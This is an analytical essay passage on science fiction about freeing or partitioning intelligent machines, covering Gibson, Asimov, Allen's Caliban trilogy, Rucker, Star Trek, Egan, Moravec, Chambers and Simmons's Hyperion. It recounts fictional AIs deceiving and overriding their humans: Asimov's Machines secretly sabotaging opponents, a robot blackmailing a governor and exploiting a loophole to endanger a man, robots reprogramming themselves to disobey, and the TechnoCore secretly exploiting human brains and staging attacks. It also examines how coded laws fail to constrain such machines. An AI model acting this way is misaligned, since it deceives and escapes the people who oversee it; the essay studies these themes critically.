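In *Count Zero* (1986) that lack of interest has ended. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the artificial intelligences choose to manifest in cyberspace as the gods and demons of Voodoo, an idea that influenced later writers. They also make bargains again. They gave Christopher Mitchell, a corporate scientist, the designs for the living computer chips he is famous for inventing. In return, and without consulting his daughter Angie, he put structures into her brain that let them speak through her. When Josef Virek, an enormously rich man whose body survives in a vat, tries to obtain their secrets and live for ever, the god of graveyards kills him inside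 a simulation.

The intelligence that bargained with Case no longer exists. A remnant of it makes small boxes of discarded objects in the family's abandoned computer cores, and remembers being everywhere before that time ended. *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988) reveals that when the network became conscious, it learned at once of the other mind at Alpha Centauri. Soon afterwards its centre failed, and the fragments took the forms of Voodoo gods because those suited them. Gibson connects the contact with the collapse but doesn't explain how one led to the other. At the end, Angie and her lover Bobby, who have died physically but are preserved in a vast store of data, set off with two other simulated personalities to meet the mind.

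The merged mind of *Neuromancer* has broken up into the gods of *Count Zero*, so if it had promised humanity anything in return for its release, nobody could say which god was bound by the promise. Most people in the later books don't know that there was a release. Hackers trade rumours of ghosts in the network, and the few who deal with the gods keep it to themselves.

### Why Asimov's robots can't simply go

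Asimov put the limits inside the machine. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, his Three Laws appeared together in the story "Runaround" in March 1942, and he credited the editor John W. Campbell with formulating them, though Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second makes it obey human orders, except where these conflict with the First. The Third makes it protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the others. Roger Clarke points out that Asimov had the laws built into the architecture of his robots' brains. By his later novels, a roboticist who wanted to leave them out would have had to redevelop the science from the beginning.

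Together, Asimov's laws make it almost impossible for a robot to leave. Someone is always in danger somewhere, and a robot that leaves has decided not to help them. Even if a robot persuaded itself that nobody near it was in danger, anyone could order it back. Any wish it had for a quieter life would count only as self-protection, which the laws rank last. The magazine Creative Computing (1983) asked whether people had any right to impose such rules on another sentient being, since that would make it a slave. Asimov's robots rarely ask this, because the laws also shape what they want.

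The First Law is meant to keep machines safe, but its clause about inaction also gives them a reason to govern in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four great Machines manage the world's economy, and they begin to make small errors that damage their human opponents. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have widened the First Law to cover humanity as a whole and concluded that they must stay in charge, even if this slightly harms a few individuals. They conceal this to avoid upsetting people. Because the law forbids them to allow harm through inaction, they can never resign.

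### Leaving people for their own good

Asimov returned to the problem in the 1980s and found a way for robots to leave without breaking the laws. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) and *Robots and Empire* (1985), humanity has split into Spacers and Settlers. The Spacers live for centuries on fifty comfortable worlds where robots do everything, and they no longer explore or change much. The Settlers leave crowded Earth for new planets and take no robots with them. The telepathic robot Giskard concludes that people should settle the galaxy in the Settlers' way, even though it will be harder and more dangerous, because robots' care has made the Spacers weak and a galaxy of Spacers would decline.

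A robot under the Three Laws couldn't act on this, because the dangers fall on individual people now and the benefits go to humanity later. Giskard and his companion Daneel Olivaw therefore reason their way to the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm, and which overrides the other three. *Isaac Asimov FAQ, Part 3/4* stresses that no engineer put this law into them and that only a very sophisticated robot can accept it. The clause about inaction had kept robots with humans, but if their care itself harms humanity, it now requires them to leave.

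At the end of *Robots and Empire*, Giskard acts on the new law by allowing a plan that will slowly make Earth radioactive, in the hope of pushing its people out to the stars. He can't be sure this is for the best, and the doubt destroys his brain. Before it fails, he passes his telepathic powers to Daneel.

The robots do not really leave, either. About twenty thousand years later, in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), humans have spread across the galaxy and mostly forgotten that robots existed, but Daneel is still at work in secret. He has helped along the science that predicts the behaviour of whole societies, and he has founded Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single mind. By the tests for separation, the robots are still in service, though unseen, and they have kept the right to decide what is good for people.

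Daneel himself knows that the Zeroth Law is flawed. A robot can estimate an injury to a person, he says, because a person is a concrete object, but humanity is an abstraction, and the robots could never decide in practice what would harm it. His remedy, which seems drastic, is to join everyone in the galaxy into one mind like Gaia's, so that humanity becomes a single thing he can look after. He leaves the choice to Golan Trevize, whose judgement he trusts, so once again one person decides for everyone else.

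Other writers noticed that the laws don't settle whether robots should go. In the authorised sequels by Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin, published in the late 1990s, robot factions fight over the question. Some cite the rule against injury and want strict non-interference, because any meddling might hurt someone. Others cite the clause about inaction and want robots to rule openly. One robot, Lodovic Trema, loses his laws when a simulation of Voltaire infects his brain. He comes to think that humanity should choose its own future, and he is the only robot among them to reach that view without needing a law to permit it.

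### The New Laws, clause by clause

Roger MacBride Allen set his trilogy *Caliban* (1993), *Inferno* (1994) and *Utopia* (1996) in Asimov's universe, and Asimov approved the outline. People on the Spacer planet Inferno depend on robots so heavily that, according to Publishers Weekly, they no longer have the will to save their world from ecological collapse. The roboticist Fredda Leving notices this dependence one morning when her robot is unavailable and she can't dress herself. A colleague has just invented the gravitonic brain, in which laws are ordinary software instead of part of the hardware, so she can write different ones. She wants robots to be partners to people.

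| Law | Asimov's version | Allen's New Law | What the robot gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Don't injure a human, or allow harm by inaction | Don't injure a human | It may leave people to run their own risks |
| Second | Obey human orders, unless the First Law forbids it | Cooperate with humans, unless the First Law forbids it | It may question an order or refuse it |
| Third | Protect yourself, unless the First or Second Law forbids it | Protect yourself, unless the First Law forbids it | Nobody can order it to destroy itself |
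| Fourth | None | Do as you like, within the other three | Time and purposes of its own |

The change to the First Law makes separation possible, because a New Law robot can walk away from a person in danger without breaking any rule. Asimov had made the same change in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), because robots kept destroying themselves by rushing to rescue workers from harmless doses of radiation. Calvin hated the change and argued that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to. The modified law would allow this, since letting go wouldn't itself injure him and failing to catch the weight would only be inaction.

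The new Third Law would have protected Andrew Martin on the road. It also counters the Settler gangs on Inferno, who talk robots into suicide for entertainment.

The revised Second Law doesn't specify whose project a robot should join when Spacers and Settlers want different things, or whether it may decline to join any. Because the Second Law overrides the Fourth, a request to stay and help ought to outrank a wish to leave. Yet many New Law robots run away, so either they don't regard a request as binding or they judge for themselves what cooperation requires, which would give them much more freedom than the wording suggests.

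Donald, a police robot with the traditional laws, makes a sharper objection to the Fourth Law in *Inferno*. According to *Isaac Asimov’s Inferno by Roger MacBride Allen*, a review of the novel, he argues that the law makes robots create desires to fill their free time, which may be why so many of them try to leave. Donald is prejudiced against the New Law robots and calls them pseudo-robots, but his argument could still be right. The Fourth Law is worded as a permission, but every other law in a robot's brain works as a compulsion, and perhaps this one does too. In that case the New Law robots want to be free for much the same reason that Wintermute does.

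### Purgatory and Valhalla

Leving's robots get new values and, almost immediately, new limits. The government sends them to an island called Purgatory to repair the planet's climate. According to the review *Inferno* (2024), only New Law robots may live on the island, and only Three Law robots on the mainland. Each New Law robot carries a range restrictor to keep it on the island. The restrictors are supposedly infallible, but smugglers soon learn to remove them and ship robots to the mainland, where people call the runaways "rustbacks". The use of restrictors suggests that nobody trusted the duty to cooperate to keep the robots at their work.

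The New Law robots aren't especially good at the work, either. Some spend a long time looking for a perfect solution and are offended by the idea of accepting 99.5 per cent efficiency. Their leader, Prospero, tries to blackmail Governor Grieg into freeing them by threatening to expose every scandal connected with the climate project. Grieg doesn't mind, because the scandals all involve his enemies. Someone murders Grieg that night, and Prospero becomes a suspect.

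After these events, the whole New Law population moves to Valhalla, an underground city that the rustbacks built. TV Tropes' *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, a fan-written guide to the trilogy, explains that they hide its location even from their few human friends because so many people and Three Law robots would like to destroy them. The release has now become a partition, though the robots have less space than those in the Moon settlements of other books, and secrecy protects them less well than a border would. In *Utopia*, the government decides to dig a new sea by crashing a comet into the planet, almost on top of Valhalla. It does not consult the robots, who learn of the plan from an information broker and have to evacuate.

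### What a rule against injury is worth

Prospero eventually finds Calvin's loophole. Simcor Beddle, a politician whose followers want obedient robots to do everything for them, sets out to destroy Valhalla with a burrowing bomb before the evacuation is complete. Prospero captures him and leaves him beside the bomb, in the path of the comet, with a trigger that will detonate the bomb if he tries to escape. Prospero breaks no law as he understands it, because Beddle will be killed either by his own movement or by a comet that people sent. The ransom note gives Prospero away because it warns that Beddle "will die" but avoids saying that anyone will kill him.

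The rule does stop a New Law robot from simply shooting Beddle, which would have been quicker and much harder to interrupt. But it protects people less as the robot gets cleverer, because a cleverer robot can see more ways to bring about a death through somebody else's actions. Prospero is not a superintelligence, and he needed only one loophole. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer, in *Robot Ethics* (2007), suspects that all attempts to govern complex robots by coded rules may be misguided, because the machine will carry out the logic and people may not like the result. New Law robots can also lie, which Three Law robots normally can't, so people can't find out what one is planning by asking it.

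Even so, Inferno's people have more assurance than Gibson's. The mind that Case helps to free has no rule against injuring anyone, and the agency that might have stopped it has already lost three officers. If it leaves people alone, that is because it has other interests, and by the next book the interests of some of its fragments have changed. It is also freer than the New Law robots. It owes nobody any work, goes where it likes, and can talk to Alpha Centauri without permission. The New Law robots have the right to do as they like, but in practice they live either on an island they can't legally leave or in a city they must keep secret.

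Caliban complicates the choice between a safe machine and a free one. Leving built him without laws as an experiment. He obeys an order only if he sees some point in it, and he defends himself when a gang tries to talk him into suicide. He argues that he has good reason not to murder people, since the police would hunt him down and shoot him. Most humans live under the same threat. It works on Caliban because he is about as strong as the police, but it wouldn't have worked on Wintermute.

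Fear of the police isn't Caliban's only reason for behaving well. SF Encyclopedia says he has complete free will and his own ethics, while TV Tropes says a single objective drives him without his knowing it. He works out where Beddle is and reaches him shortly before the impact. He thinks Beddle and Prospero are both evil, but Prospero has also murdered robots of his own kind in Valhalla. Caliban kills Prospero and saves Beddle.

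A Three Law robot called Unit Dee still has to steer the comet. Her operators have told her that the planet is a simulation with nobody on it, because the First Law would otherwise stop her from dropping a comet there. When Donald learns that Beddle is in danger, the same law forces him to tell her the truth, and she shuts down. When she wakes, very little time is left, and Caliban has sent a message that he is handling Beddle's rescue. She asks the governor, Alvar Kresh, whether he believes it. Kresh, who once hunted Caliban as a dangerous machine, says that he does, and she goes back to work on the comet.

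## Giving machines a place of their own: the Moon, other planets and outer space

Allen's New Law robots hide their city because they share a planet with people who want to destroy it. They need very little of what makes a planet fit for humans, so they might have done better somewhere without any. That is the idea behind partition. The case for it has three premises:

- Machines don't need air, water or warmth, so they can live where people would die.
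- Such places contain energy and raw materials that people can't easily use.
- Two peoples who use different places and different resources have nothing to fight over.

If all this is true, neither side gives up much in a partition, and it hardly needs enforcing. Most of the stories support the claims about air and raw materials, but far fewer support the claim that there would be nothing to fight over.

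### How the boppers won the Moon

Rucker's *The Ware Tetralogy* (2010) collects his four novels about robots called boppers. In *Software*, the scientist Cobb Anderson has designed robots that live on the Moon, build copies of themselves and evolve, as he intended. The army plans to direct them from a control centre at a Florida spaceport. Each robot has ten months to earn the parts for its copy. A machine called the One also wipes part of each robot's memory every ten months, so that the robot has to find new solutions to old problems.

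At first the boppers obey a version of Asimov's laws. In 2001, after an unusually long session with the One, a robot called Ralph Numbers finds that he can refuse to obey. He tells the humans and shows the other boppers how to reprogram themselves. The authorities on Earth try Anderson for treason. Like the Pentagon in *Golem XIV*, they had relied on built-in obedience to control machines that were free to evolve.

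The boppers' needs are nearly the opposite of human ones, and Rucker's Moon suits them better than Earth does. Their circuits fail above about ten degrees Kelvin. (Rucker calls this the temperature of liquid oxygen, which is some eighty degrees warmer.) Their city, Disky, has more roofs than walls, because its buildings only have to keep off sunlight and meteorites. When someone shoots away the parasol that shades Ralph, he has about ten minutes before the heat destroys him. A friend later rebuilds him from a copy of his mind, and he loses only a few hours of memory.

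This gives the two peoples a border that needs no guards. The only human settlement is a heated dome. Boppers have to bring a refrigerator on wheels to enter it, and humans need a pressure suit to leave. Even inside, humans don't have the place to themselves, because the hotel in the middle of the dome is itself a large bopper that brews the beer and listens to everything the guests say.

### What the boppers sell and what they steal

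Boppers grow human kidneys, livers and hearts in underground tanks and sell them to Earth. Humans get protection or obedience only if they pay for it. A policeman who looks after the spaceport warehouses complains that nobody would have to pay the robots' prices if the robots were still under control. In return the boppers want money, minerals and almost anything that carries information. Visitors who land at Disky meet a crowd of robots asking for mercury, cameras and newspapers from Earth. The robot that carries Anderson to his hotel finds money dull and accepts a handkerchief as the fare.

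The boppers' curiosity becomes dangerous when it turns to human minds, which Ralph finds unlike any bopper program. The biggest boppers, some as large as a city block, have started collecting human minds. A robot can copy another robot's mind through a cable, but copying a human mind means cutting up the brain. The big boppers therefore use a gang in Florida called the Little Kidders, who appear to eat their victims' brains. One member is a robot with a small laboratory in his chest that extracts the memories.

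The boppers want Anderson's mind most. They send him $25,000 and promise to make him immortal by rebuilding his body with organs from their tanks, but they don't tell him that they mean to cut up his brain. Ralph owes Anderson his freedom but still helps arrange this. He reasons that a person is a pattern of information, that the pattern will survive, and that Anderson would agree if he knew, but nobody asks Anderson. The boppers take his brain apart and run his mind as software on Earth, in a machine that travels in an ice-cream truck to keep cold.

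The boppers have nearly the whole Moon, and their conflict with humans is over human brains, which grow only on Earth, rather than land, water or sunlight. Dividing territory can end disputes over it, but it makes trade more important, and a trader who can't buy what it wants may steal it. Distance doesn't protect Earth much, because the boppers can ship robots there as freight. They send a robot double of Anderson in a crate marked as kidneys, and a second robot takes the place of the policeman's son, Sta-Hi, who goes to the Moon with Anderson.

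Even if humans wanted to negotiate, they would have trouble finding anyone to deal with, because the boppers have no government, and Ralph is proud of that. Their society is also splitting. A chip factory called GAX locks out its workers and kills two of them with a disk of glass when they try to break in, and many smaller boppers fear that the big ones mean to absorb them. The diggers, who mine the Moon, think it is evil to take human brains and are ready to use violence to stop it. A treaty with the diggers wouldn't bind the big boppers, though a human attack on the Moon would probably hit both groups.

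That more or less happens in the sequel, Rucker's *Wetware* (1988). Humans have taken over Disky, and the boppers live in tunnels below the surface, where they learn to put their own software into human DNA. A bopper named Berenice, who hopes to unite the two kinds of life, plants an embryo in Della Taze, a woman living on the Moon. Della goes home to Earth and gives birth to a boy, Manchile, who grows up within weeks and starts fathering children who also carry bopper software. People on Earth see this as a fast-breeding invasion, which is reasonable because nobody asked for their consent.

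A human company retaliates with the mould that destroys the boppers' chips, wiping out the robots on the Moon. The mould also infects the clever plastic that they wear as skin. As Anders and Krell explain, the result is a new kind of creature called a moldie, part machine and part organism, and in the later novels these successors to the boppers live among people on Earth again to some extent.

### A planet for the nanites

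Rucker's humans and robots make individual deals but never a general one. In "Evolution", a 1989 episode of the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, humans and machines reach a settlement in less than a day. *Evolution (episode)*, an article in the fan-written encyclopedia Memory Alpha, describes the episode scene by scene.

The starship *Enterprise* is carrying an astrophysicist, Paul Stubbs, to observe a stellar explosion that happens once every 196 years. Seventeen-year-old Wesley Crusher is doing a school project on nanites, medical robots small enough to enter a living cell. He lets some of them work together, falls asleep and leaves their container open. The nanites get into the ship's computer, consume its memory and multiply. Stubbs has spent twenty years preparing his experiment and wants them dead. Captain Picard replies that he can't exterminate something that may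 be intelligent.

While the crew tries weak bursts of gamma radiation to slow the nanites down, Stubbs fires a strong one and kills all those in the upper part of the computer core. The survivors flood the bridge with poisonous gas. Data, an android officer, takes this attack on life support as evidence that they are intelligent, because it is a direct response to the killing. They later give Stubbs an electric shock in his quarters. Picard then decides to kill them after all, and his crew is preparing the radiation when Data finally makes contact.

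The nanites don't trust the humans and refuse a ceasefire, according to the official synopsis reproduced by TrekCore. Data then offers to let them enter his body and speak through it. Worf, the security officer, objects that this would give them control of a senior officer. He is right about the risk, but the offer works because the nanites could damage Data if the humans were lying, whereas Picard would have risked nothing by promising good behaviour.

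The nanites speak through Data and ask why the humans attacked them. Picard says that the humans misunderstood, which is hardly true of Stubbs, who knew that his shot would kill. The nanites say that they meant no harm and were only looking for raw materials. Stubbs is more honest than Picard. He apologises for the deaths and says that he was protecting his life's work. Both sides agree to stop fighting, and the nanites ask to leave the ship because it is too small for them. Stubbs uses his influence to get them a planet, Kavis Alpha IV. The nanites leave Data unharmed and help to rebuild the computer in time for the experiment.

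The deal between the nanites and the crew is good for everyone, largely because space is abundant. The nanites ate the computer because it was the only food within reach, and a planet offers them far more. They have no use for human brains. The Federation, the alliance of planets that the ship serves, can apparently spare a world on the word of one scientist. Each side also had leverage during the talks, since the nanites could wreck the ship and the crew could irradiate them.

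Once the nanites move out, the crew has no such hold over them, and the agreement contains nothing to replace it. Nobody asks whether the nanites may leave their planet or how many of them there may be, although they have gone from medical instruments to a civilisation in about a day. Memory Alpha quotes the episode's director, Winrich Kolbe, who considered the loss of control over the nanites a very serious issue that the episode hadn't dealt with properly. The nanites also have reason to complain, because the name of their new home suggests that it is near the star that explodes every 196 years. Memory Alpha doesn't record anyone mentioning this during the talks.

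### An offer of rescue that nobody can check

In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), the descendants of humanity have lived apart for centuries and rarely quarrel. The fleshers have biological bodies, many of them genetically altered, and live on Earth. The gleisners are robots with human minds and have moved into space. The citizens of the polises are software running on supercomputers buried deep underground. Some descend from people whose brains were scanned, and others begin life as software. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises the opening chapter, in which one of these minds, Yatima, grows from a set of instructions that resembles a genome.

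Of all these stories, *Diaspora* comes closest to satisfying the premises of partition. No group takes another's brains or computers. The gleisners have the solar system beyond Earth to themselves. The polises share Earth with the fleshers but need only some power and a safe place for their hardware, and their citizens have whatever scenery they like inside.

A burst of gamma rays ends this partition, not a random mutation, as Anders and Krell write. A mutation does account for Yatima's unusual birth. On the Moon, a gleisner astronomer named Karpal is studying gravitational waves from two neutron stars that orbit each other. By the accepted theory, they should take millions of years to collide. Karpal finds that they will collide within days, and that the radiation will strip away the ozone layer and ruin life on the Earth's surface. The polises will be safe underground.

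Yatima and a friend, Inoshiro, once visited a flesher town at Atlanta in a pair of abandoned gleisner bodies. They return in the same bodies to warn people and offer everyone a place in the polises. A flesher who accepts must let microscopic machines read the brain, which destroys the body.

A sensible flesher has several reasons to doubt the visitors. The evidence comes from an instrument on the Moon that belongs to the gleisners, while the sky over Atlanta looks normal. Their story conflicts with known physics, and the deadline leaves no time for an independent check. Worst of all, the proposed rescue would turn fleshers into software, which they or their ancestors refused to become. Someone trying to trick the last biological humans into giving up their bodies would tell much the same story, and some at the meeting conclude that the visitors have made it up.

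The visitors are telling the truth. The burst arrives and kills a great many fleshers, either directly or by collapsing the ecosystems around them. Liana, one of the couple who had welcomed Yatima on the first visit, is among the dead. Yatima saves Liana's partner, Orlando, by scanning him when he is close to death.

This could happen without anyone behaving badly. The polises had left the fleshers alone for centuries, as good neighbours in a partition should, so the fleshers had no experience of being helped by them either. A record of harmlessness is some reason to believe that a stranger won't attack, but a much weaker reason to let the stranger dissolve your body. Yatima gets a hearing mainly because of one earlier visit, and because Atlanta is home to the bridgers, fleshers who have altered themselves to understand other kinds of people.

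A little more contact would have helped. If the fleshers had kept one astronomer at Karpal's detector, somebody they trusted could have confirmed the warning. They would still have had to decide whether life as software was worth having, and some would surely have refused, but they could have stopped arguing about whether the burst was real.

### Moravec's plan for a human reserve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed separate territories for humans and machines in the real world. In *Mind Children* (1988), he anticipated robots that could carry on human culture and improve themselves without people, and wrote that our DNA would then be out of a job. His 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described how humans might live alongside such machines, and his book *Robot* (1999) developed the idea at length.

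In Moravec's account, robots first take over farming and manufacturing, and people are left working mostly to amuse one another. The robots don't spend their earnings on entertainment, so wealth accumulates in the companies that own them. Moravec expects voters to respond by taxing those companies and distributing the money through something like the American social security system, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

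Moravec forecasts that by about 2050 many companies will have no humans in them. These companies will be able to own property and make contracts, as companies can now, but not vote. He sees no need for qualms about keeping very superior minds in what he calls bondage, because engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role. He compares such robots to the workers in an ant colony. This extends Asimov's approach to a whole economy, and the complaint that Asimov's robots are slaves applies equally here.

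In Moravec's scenario, Earth remains a home for humans. High taxes on large or dangerous plants push companies to do their research in space, where a small machine landed on an asteroid could use local material and sunlight to grow into a factory of almost any size. The Moon might be off limits, at least to companies that would change how it looks. Moravec considers the sunlit vacuum of space good for electronics, though deadly to living things. In Rudy Rucker's *Software*, however, sunlight is a problem for the robot Ralph Numbers.

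The same border applies to people who want to become more than human. Anyone may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits. To go further, they must give up their legal standing as humans, including the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they receive complete freedom and enough money to set up a home in space, with no further help or interference from Earth. Moravec suggests that voters might let an emigrant leave a copy behind, altered so that it prefers to stay.

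Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", a word that also covers the space divisions of companies that have gone bankrupt. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes the bodies he imagines for them, some like giant bushes whose branches end in trillions of atom-sized fingers.

Humans write the rules in this scheme, but machines do nearly all the enforcing:

| Rule | Who is meant to enforce it |
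|---|---|
| Companies pay the taxes that support humans | Voters, through fines, restrictions and dissolution, using force hired from other companies if necessary |
| Companies obey the law | The companies themselves, because the law is part of their software |
| Rogue companies must not do harm | Law-abiding companies, whose "police" clauses make them withhold services or fight |
| No company may grow too powerful | Antitrust clauses that make large companies divide |
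| Nobody on Earth may become superhuman | Companies, which may not sell people dangerous powers; anyone who wants more must emigrate |
| Nothing in space may threaten Earth | Law-abiding companies, acting as a planetary defence |

Nearly everything therefore depends on the built-in laws. Moravec believes that companies made this way would have no desire to cheat, though he admits that they might interpret the laws creatively and that people would need a period of tuning to get the wording right. It would take a lot of tuning to rule out interpretations like that of Allen's Prospero, who left a man beside a bomb without technically injuring him. Moravec's scheme has the advantage that many companies watch one another, so a single bad interpretation needn't be fatal. But if they all have the same core laws, they may all find the same loophole.

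The laws also weaken with distance. Moravec expects that company divisions cut off in space will rarely meet the situations their laws cover, and that the laws will matter less and less as the machines rewrite themselves without human voters. The machines are in effect released, though nobody decides to release them. He also expects space to develop faster than Earth because it has more competition and fewer restrictions, which would leave the companies that defend Earth in the slower economy.

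Moravec gives a reason to hope that the Exes will behave. They may live for ever and can remember dealings with billions of others, so an honest one will find partners more easily than a cheat will. That is plausible for trade between Exes, but less so for trade with humans, who may have nothing that an Ex wants to buy. Moravec also predicts that an Ex which falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, its matter and energy put to someone else's use, and he thinks this may be routine for humans who emigrate too late. He doesn't explain why a planet full of people who never emigrate would fare better, particularly if the machines come to want its share of the Sun's energy.

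Moravec may not have expected the partition to last for ever. In an interview with Charles Platt, *Superhumanism* (1995), he says he expects the civilisation in space eventually to absorb Earth, and he regards this as desirable. He isn't worried, he tells Platt, because the robots will love us. His partition is best understood as a way to provide for humans for as long as they last. Dan Simmons later gave Moravec's name to a race of robots in the novel *Ilium* (2003). They live on the moons of Jupiter and, Anders and Krell note, lost touch with humans more than two thousand years ago.

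### A promise that binds only the humans

Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), published two decades after the other stories, has a much simpler arrangement. On an inhabited moon called Panga, factory robots became conscious and stopped working. The humans invited them to stay as free citizens, but the robots had only ever known things that people had designed, and they wanted to see the wilderness. They left for the forest two hundred years before the story begins.

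Strange Horizons summarises the terms, which the characters call the Parting Promise. Humans will not try to contact the robots, which may come back if and how they choose. The robots promise nothing in return, so only the humans can break the agreement, and nobody is responsible for stopping them.

The promise has nevertheless held. Chambers's humans rebuilt their economy to run without robots, so they don't need the robots' labour back. They also returned half of their moon to nature, which makes the promise easy to keep by staying out of the woods. In other partitions the machines take places that people can't use, but these humans gave up land with air, water and wildlife.

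The robots ask for very little. They don't expand or make themselves cleverer, and they build new robots from the parts of old ones, which is what "wild-built" means. A promise to leave them alone is therefore about as easy to keep after two centuries as it was on the first day. Moravec's voters could not assume the same of a promise to the Exes.

The terms also let the robots return, and one named Mosscap eventually does. Mosscap has volunteered to find out how humans are getting on, and the first one it meets is Dex, a monk who travels from town to town serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Dex has gone into the wilderness to look for crickets and isn't pleased to have company. Mosscap is far easier to trust than Yatima was at Atlanta, because Dex doesn't have to give up a body or believe anything about neutron stars. Mosscap only wants to walk with Dex to an old hermitage and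 ask what humans need. Dex, who has food, friends and work that people admire, can't think of an answer.

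## Independence with continued services: the TechnoCore in Hyperion

Chambers's humans could let their robots go because they rebuilt the economy to run without them. A less patient society might settle for secession, recognising the machines as independent while still using what they make. Secession concerns who governs whom, so the machines may live anywhere, including in the wiring of people's houses, whereas partition concerns where each side lives, whether or not they trade. A province secedes in a similar way when it leaves a country but keeps the currency and the electricity grid.

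Machines that secede but keep trading with humans may have a reason to keep the peace that distant machines lack, because both sides would lose something by quarrelling. But this requires both sides to know what they are giving and getting, and to be able to stop. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the humans don't know what they are giving the TechnoCore and think they can't stop dealing with it.

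### The terms as people understand them

*Hyperion* is set centuries from now, when a black hole has apparently swallowed Old Earth and most of humanity lives under a government called the Hegemony. Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*, counts two hundred worlds and moons across a thousand light-years. The TechnoCore, or Core, is a civilisation of artificial intelligences that broke away from human control more than three centuries before the story begins. According to TV Tropes, the Core at first seems to be an exception to the usual rule that artificial intelligences turn on people, because it appears to coexist peacefully with humanity.

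The Core still advises the Hegemony through a council of artificial intelligences. The council's spokesman, Councilor Albedo, appears at meetings as a projected image. The Core makes forecasts and watches over the computer networks. It spends the rest of its time on projects it doesn't explain.

The Core's most important service is the farcaster, a portal that people step through to reach another planet. Rich people own houses whose rooms are on different planets, and farms on the planet Renaissance Minor feed the planet-wide city of Renaissance Vector. Ahonen (2022), in *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish thesis on the machines of *Hyperion*, notes that the Core developed most of the Hegemony's technology, that its citizens rely on the portals every day, and that the machines work almost entirely out of human sight. Palmer (1999), in *Galactic Empires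 and the Contemporary Extravaganza*, compares the citizens to rich people living off their parents' money, because they have handed work over to technology and no longer see anyone doing it.

On these terms, humans get instant travel, good advice and a great deal of leisure. The Core gets its freedom and, so far as anyone knows, nothing else, an imbalance that too few people worry about.

The Ousters, humans who left for deep space, worried about depending on the Core. They turned down its technology and altered their own bodies to live in space. The Hegemony regards them as barbarians. They are the only evidence in the novels that people can manage without the Core, although it took them generations to adapt.

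### The terms as they turn out to be

Investigating the Core is dangerous. Brawne Lamia, a private detective, enters its part of cyberspace with a hacker friend, BB Surbringer, who dies on the trip. In the passage that Shmoop's *The TechnoCore* quotes, she compares the two of them to insects under elephants' feet. Lamia learns more from her lover Johnny, a cybrid (an artificial intelligence in a human body) whose personality the Core modelled on the poet John Keats. He takes her to meet Ummon, one of the Core's senior minds, which talks in riddles but answers a surprising number of questions.

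Lamia and others make discoveries that change nearly every term of the secession. The Core, which nobody in the Hegemony had been able to locate, resides in the farcaster network. When people pass through the portals, the Core secretly uses their brains as extra computing power. It needs this power for its main project, designing an Ultimate Intelligence, or machine god. Rucker's boppers also wanted human brains, but the Core can use them without killing people.

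Readers could miss the Core's need for humans as easily as the Hegemony did. Kara.Reviews' review of *The Fall of Hyperion* admits to having concluded from the first novel that the Core considered humanity irrelevant. The second novel reveals that the Core needs humans, at least for now.

The official history is false too. The Consul, a diplomat known only by that title, has learned that the loss of Old Earth was deliberate. Auramo (2013), in *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine*, quotes his account, in which parts of the Core and their partners in the young Hegemony government planned both the disaster and the exodus that followed. So a few humans once knew some of the real terms and presumably thought them worth having.

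Ummon compares the Core to the Europeans who brought rifles, horses and beads to the Sioux. It says the Core enslaved people with "devices you could neither build nor understand" and lost itself in doing so. Auramo reads the novels as a story about colonialism in which the Hegemony is both colonizer and colonized. As the Hegemony brings new planets into the network, it wipes out any species that might compete with humans, while the Core plans something similar for humans. The Consul's grandfather blew up the first portal on his lover's planet, Maui-Covenant, to keep the colonists out, but they came anyway.

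The machines themselves disagree about what should happen to humanity, and Webb distinguishes three factions:

- The Stables want to go on coexisting with humans.
- The Volatiles want to get rid of humans altogether.
- The Ultimates are prepared to make way for a new order, which in practice means the Ultimate Intelligence.

SF Encyclopedia's *Simmons, Dan* describes only two camps, one that thinks the universe needs disorder to thrive and one that thinks it needs order. Counting the Ultimates as a third camp matters for the humans, because the Stables can't protect them if the Ultimates side with the Volatiles. Even the Stables are poor allies, since they want to preserve a coexistence in which the Core uses people's brains without their permission.

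### Why Gladstone destroys the portals

The crisis begins as a war with the Ousters, who invade the planet Hyperion. The Hegemony sends its fleets there, and then ships that look like the Ousters' attack the central worlds it has left undefended. Meina Gladstone, the Hegemony's elected leader, learns who is really responsible from three sources:

1. The Consul meets the Ouster leaders and reports that they have attacked only Hyperion. Nobody but the Core could have launched the other attacks.
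2. An admiral sends her a recording of an autopsy on one of the invaders. The body destroys itself, as the bodies of the Core's cybrids do.
3. Joseph Severn, a second cybrid copy of Keats, tells her in a dream that the Core lives inside the farcaster network.

The Consul's report and the autopsy support each other and together make a strong case that the Core is attacking. The evidence for where the Core lives is much weaker. It rests on a dream, and Severn is a mind the Core built, whose body has just died of tuberculosis. If he is lying or mistaken, Gladstone will wreck human civilisation and leave the Core unharmed.

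Gladstone's alternatives are poor. The Core has offered her a weapon that would kill the Ousters around Hyperion along with everyone on the planet's surface. Using it would eliminate the only people who live without the Core and leave her citizens as dependent as before. Closing a few portals wouldn't help, since the Core could carry on in the rest. Humans invented their own starship drive and might have replaced the portals with ships over several decades, but the invaders are already arriving.

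She also can't negotiate, because her only serious threat is to destroy the network, and making that threat would give the Core time to move or strike first. She can't consult the public either. The Hegemony is a direct democracy whose citizens debate and vote over the computer networks, so a referendum on destroying the Core would reveal the plan to the Core.

Gladstone orders her forces to destroy the whole network at once. General Morpurgo sets out with the Core's weapon, supposedly to use it at Hyperion, and times his journey so that he and the weapon are inside the network when it is destroyed.

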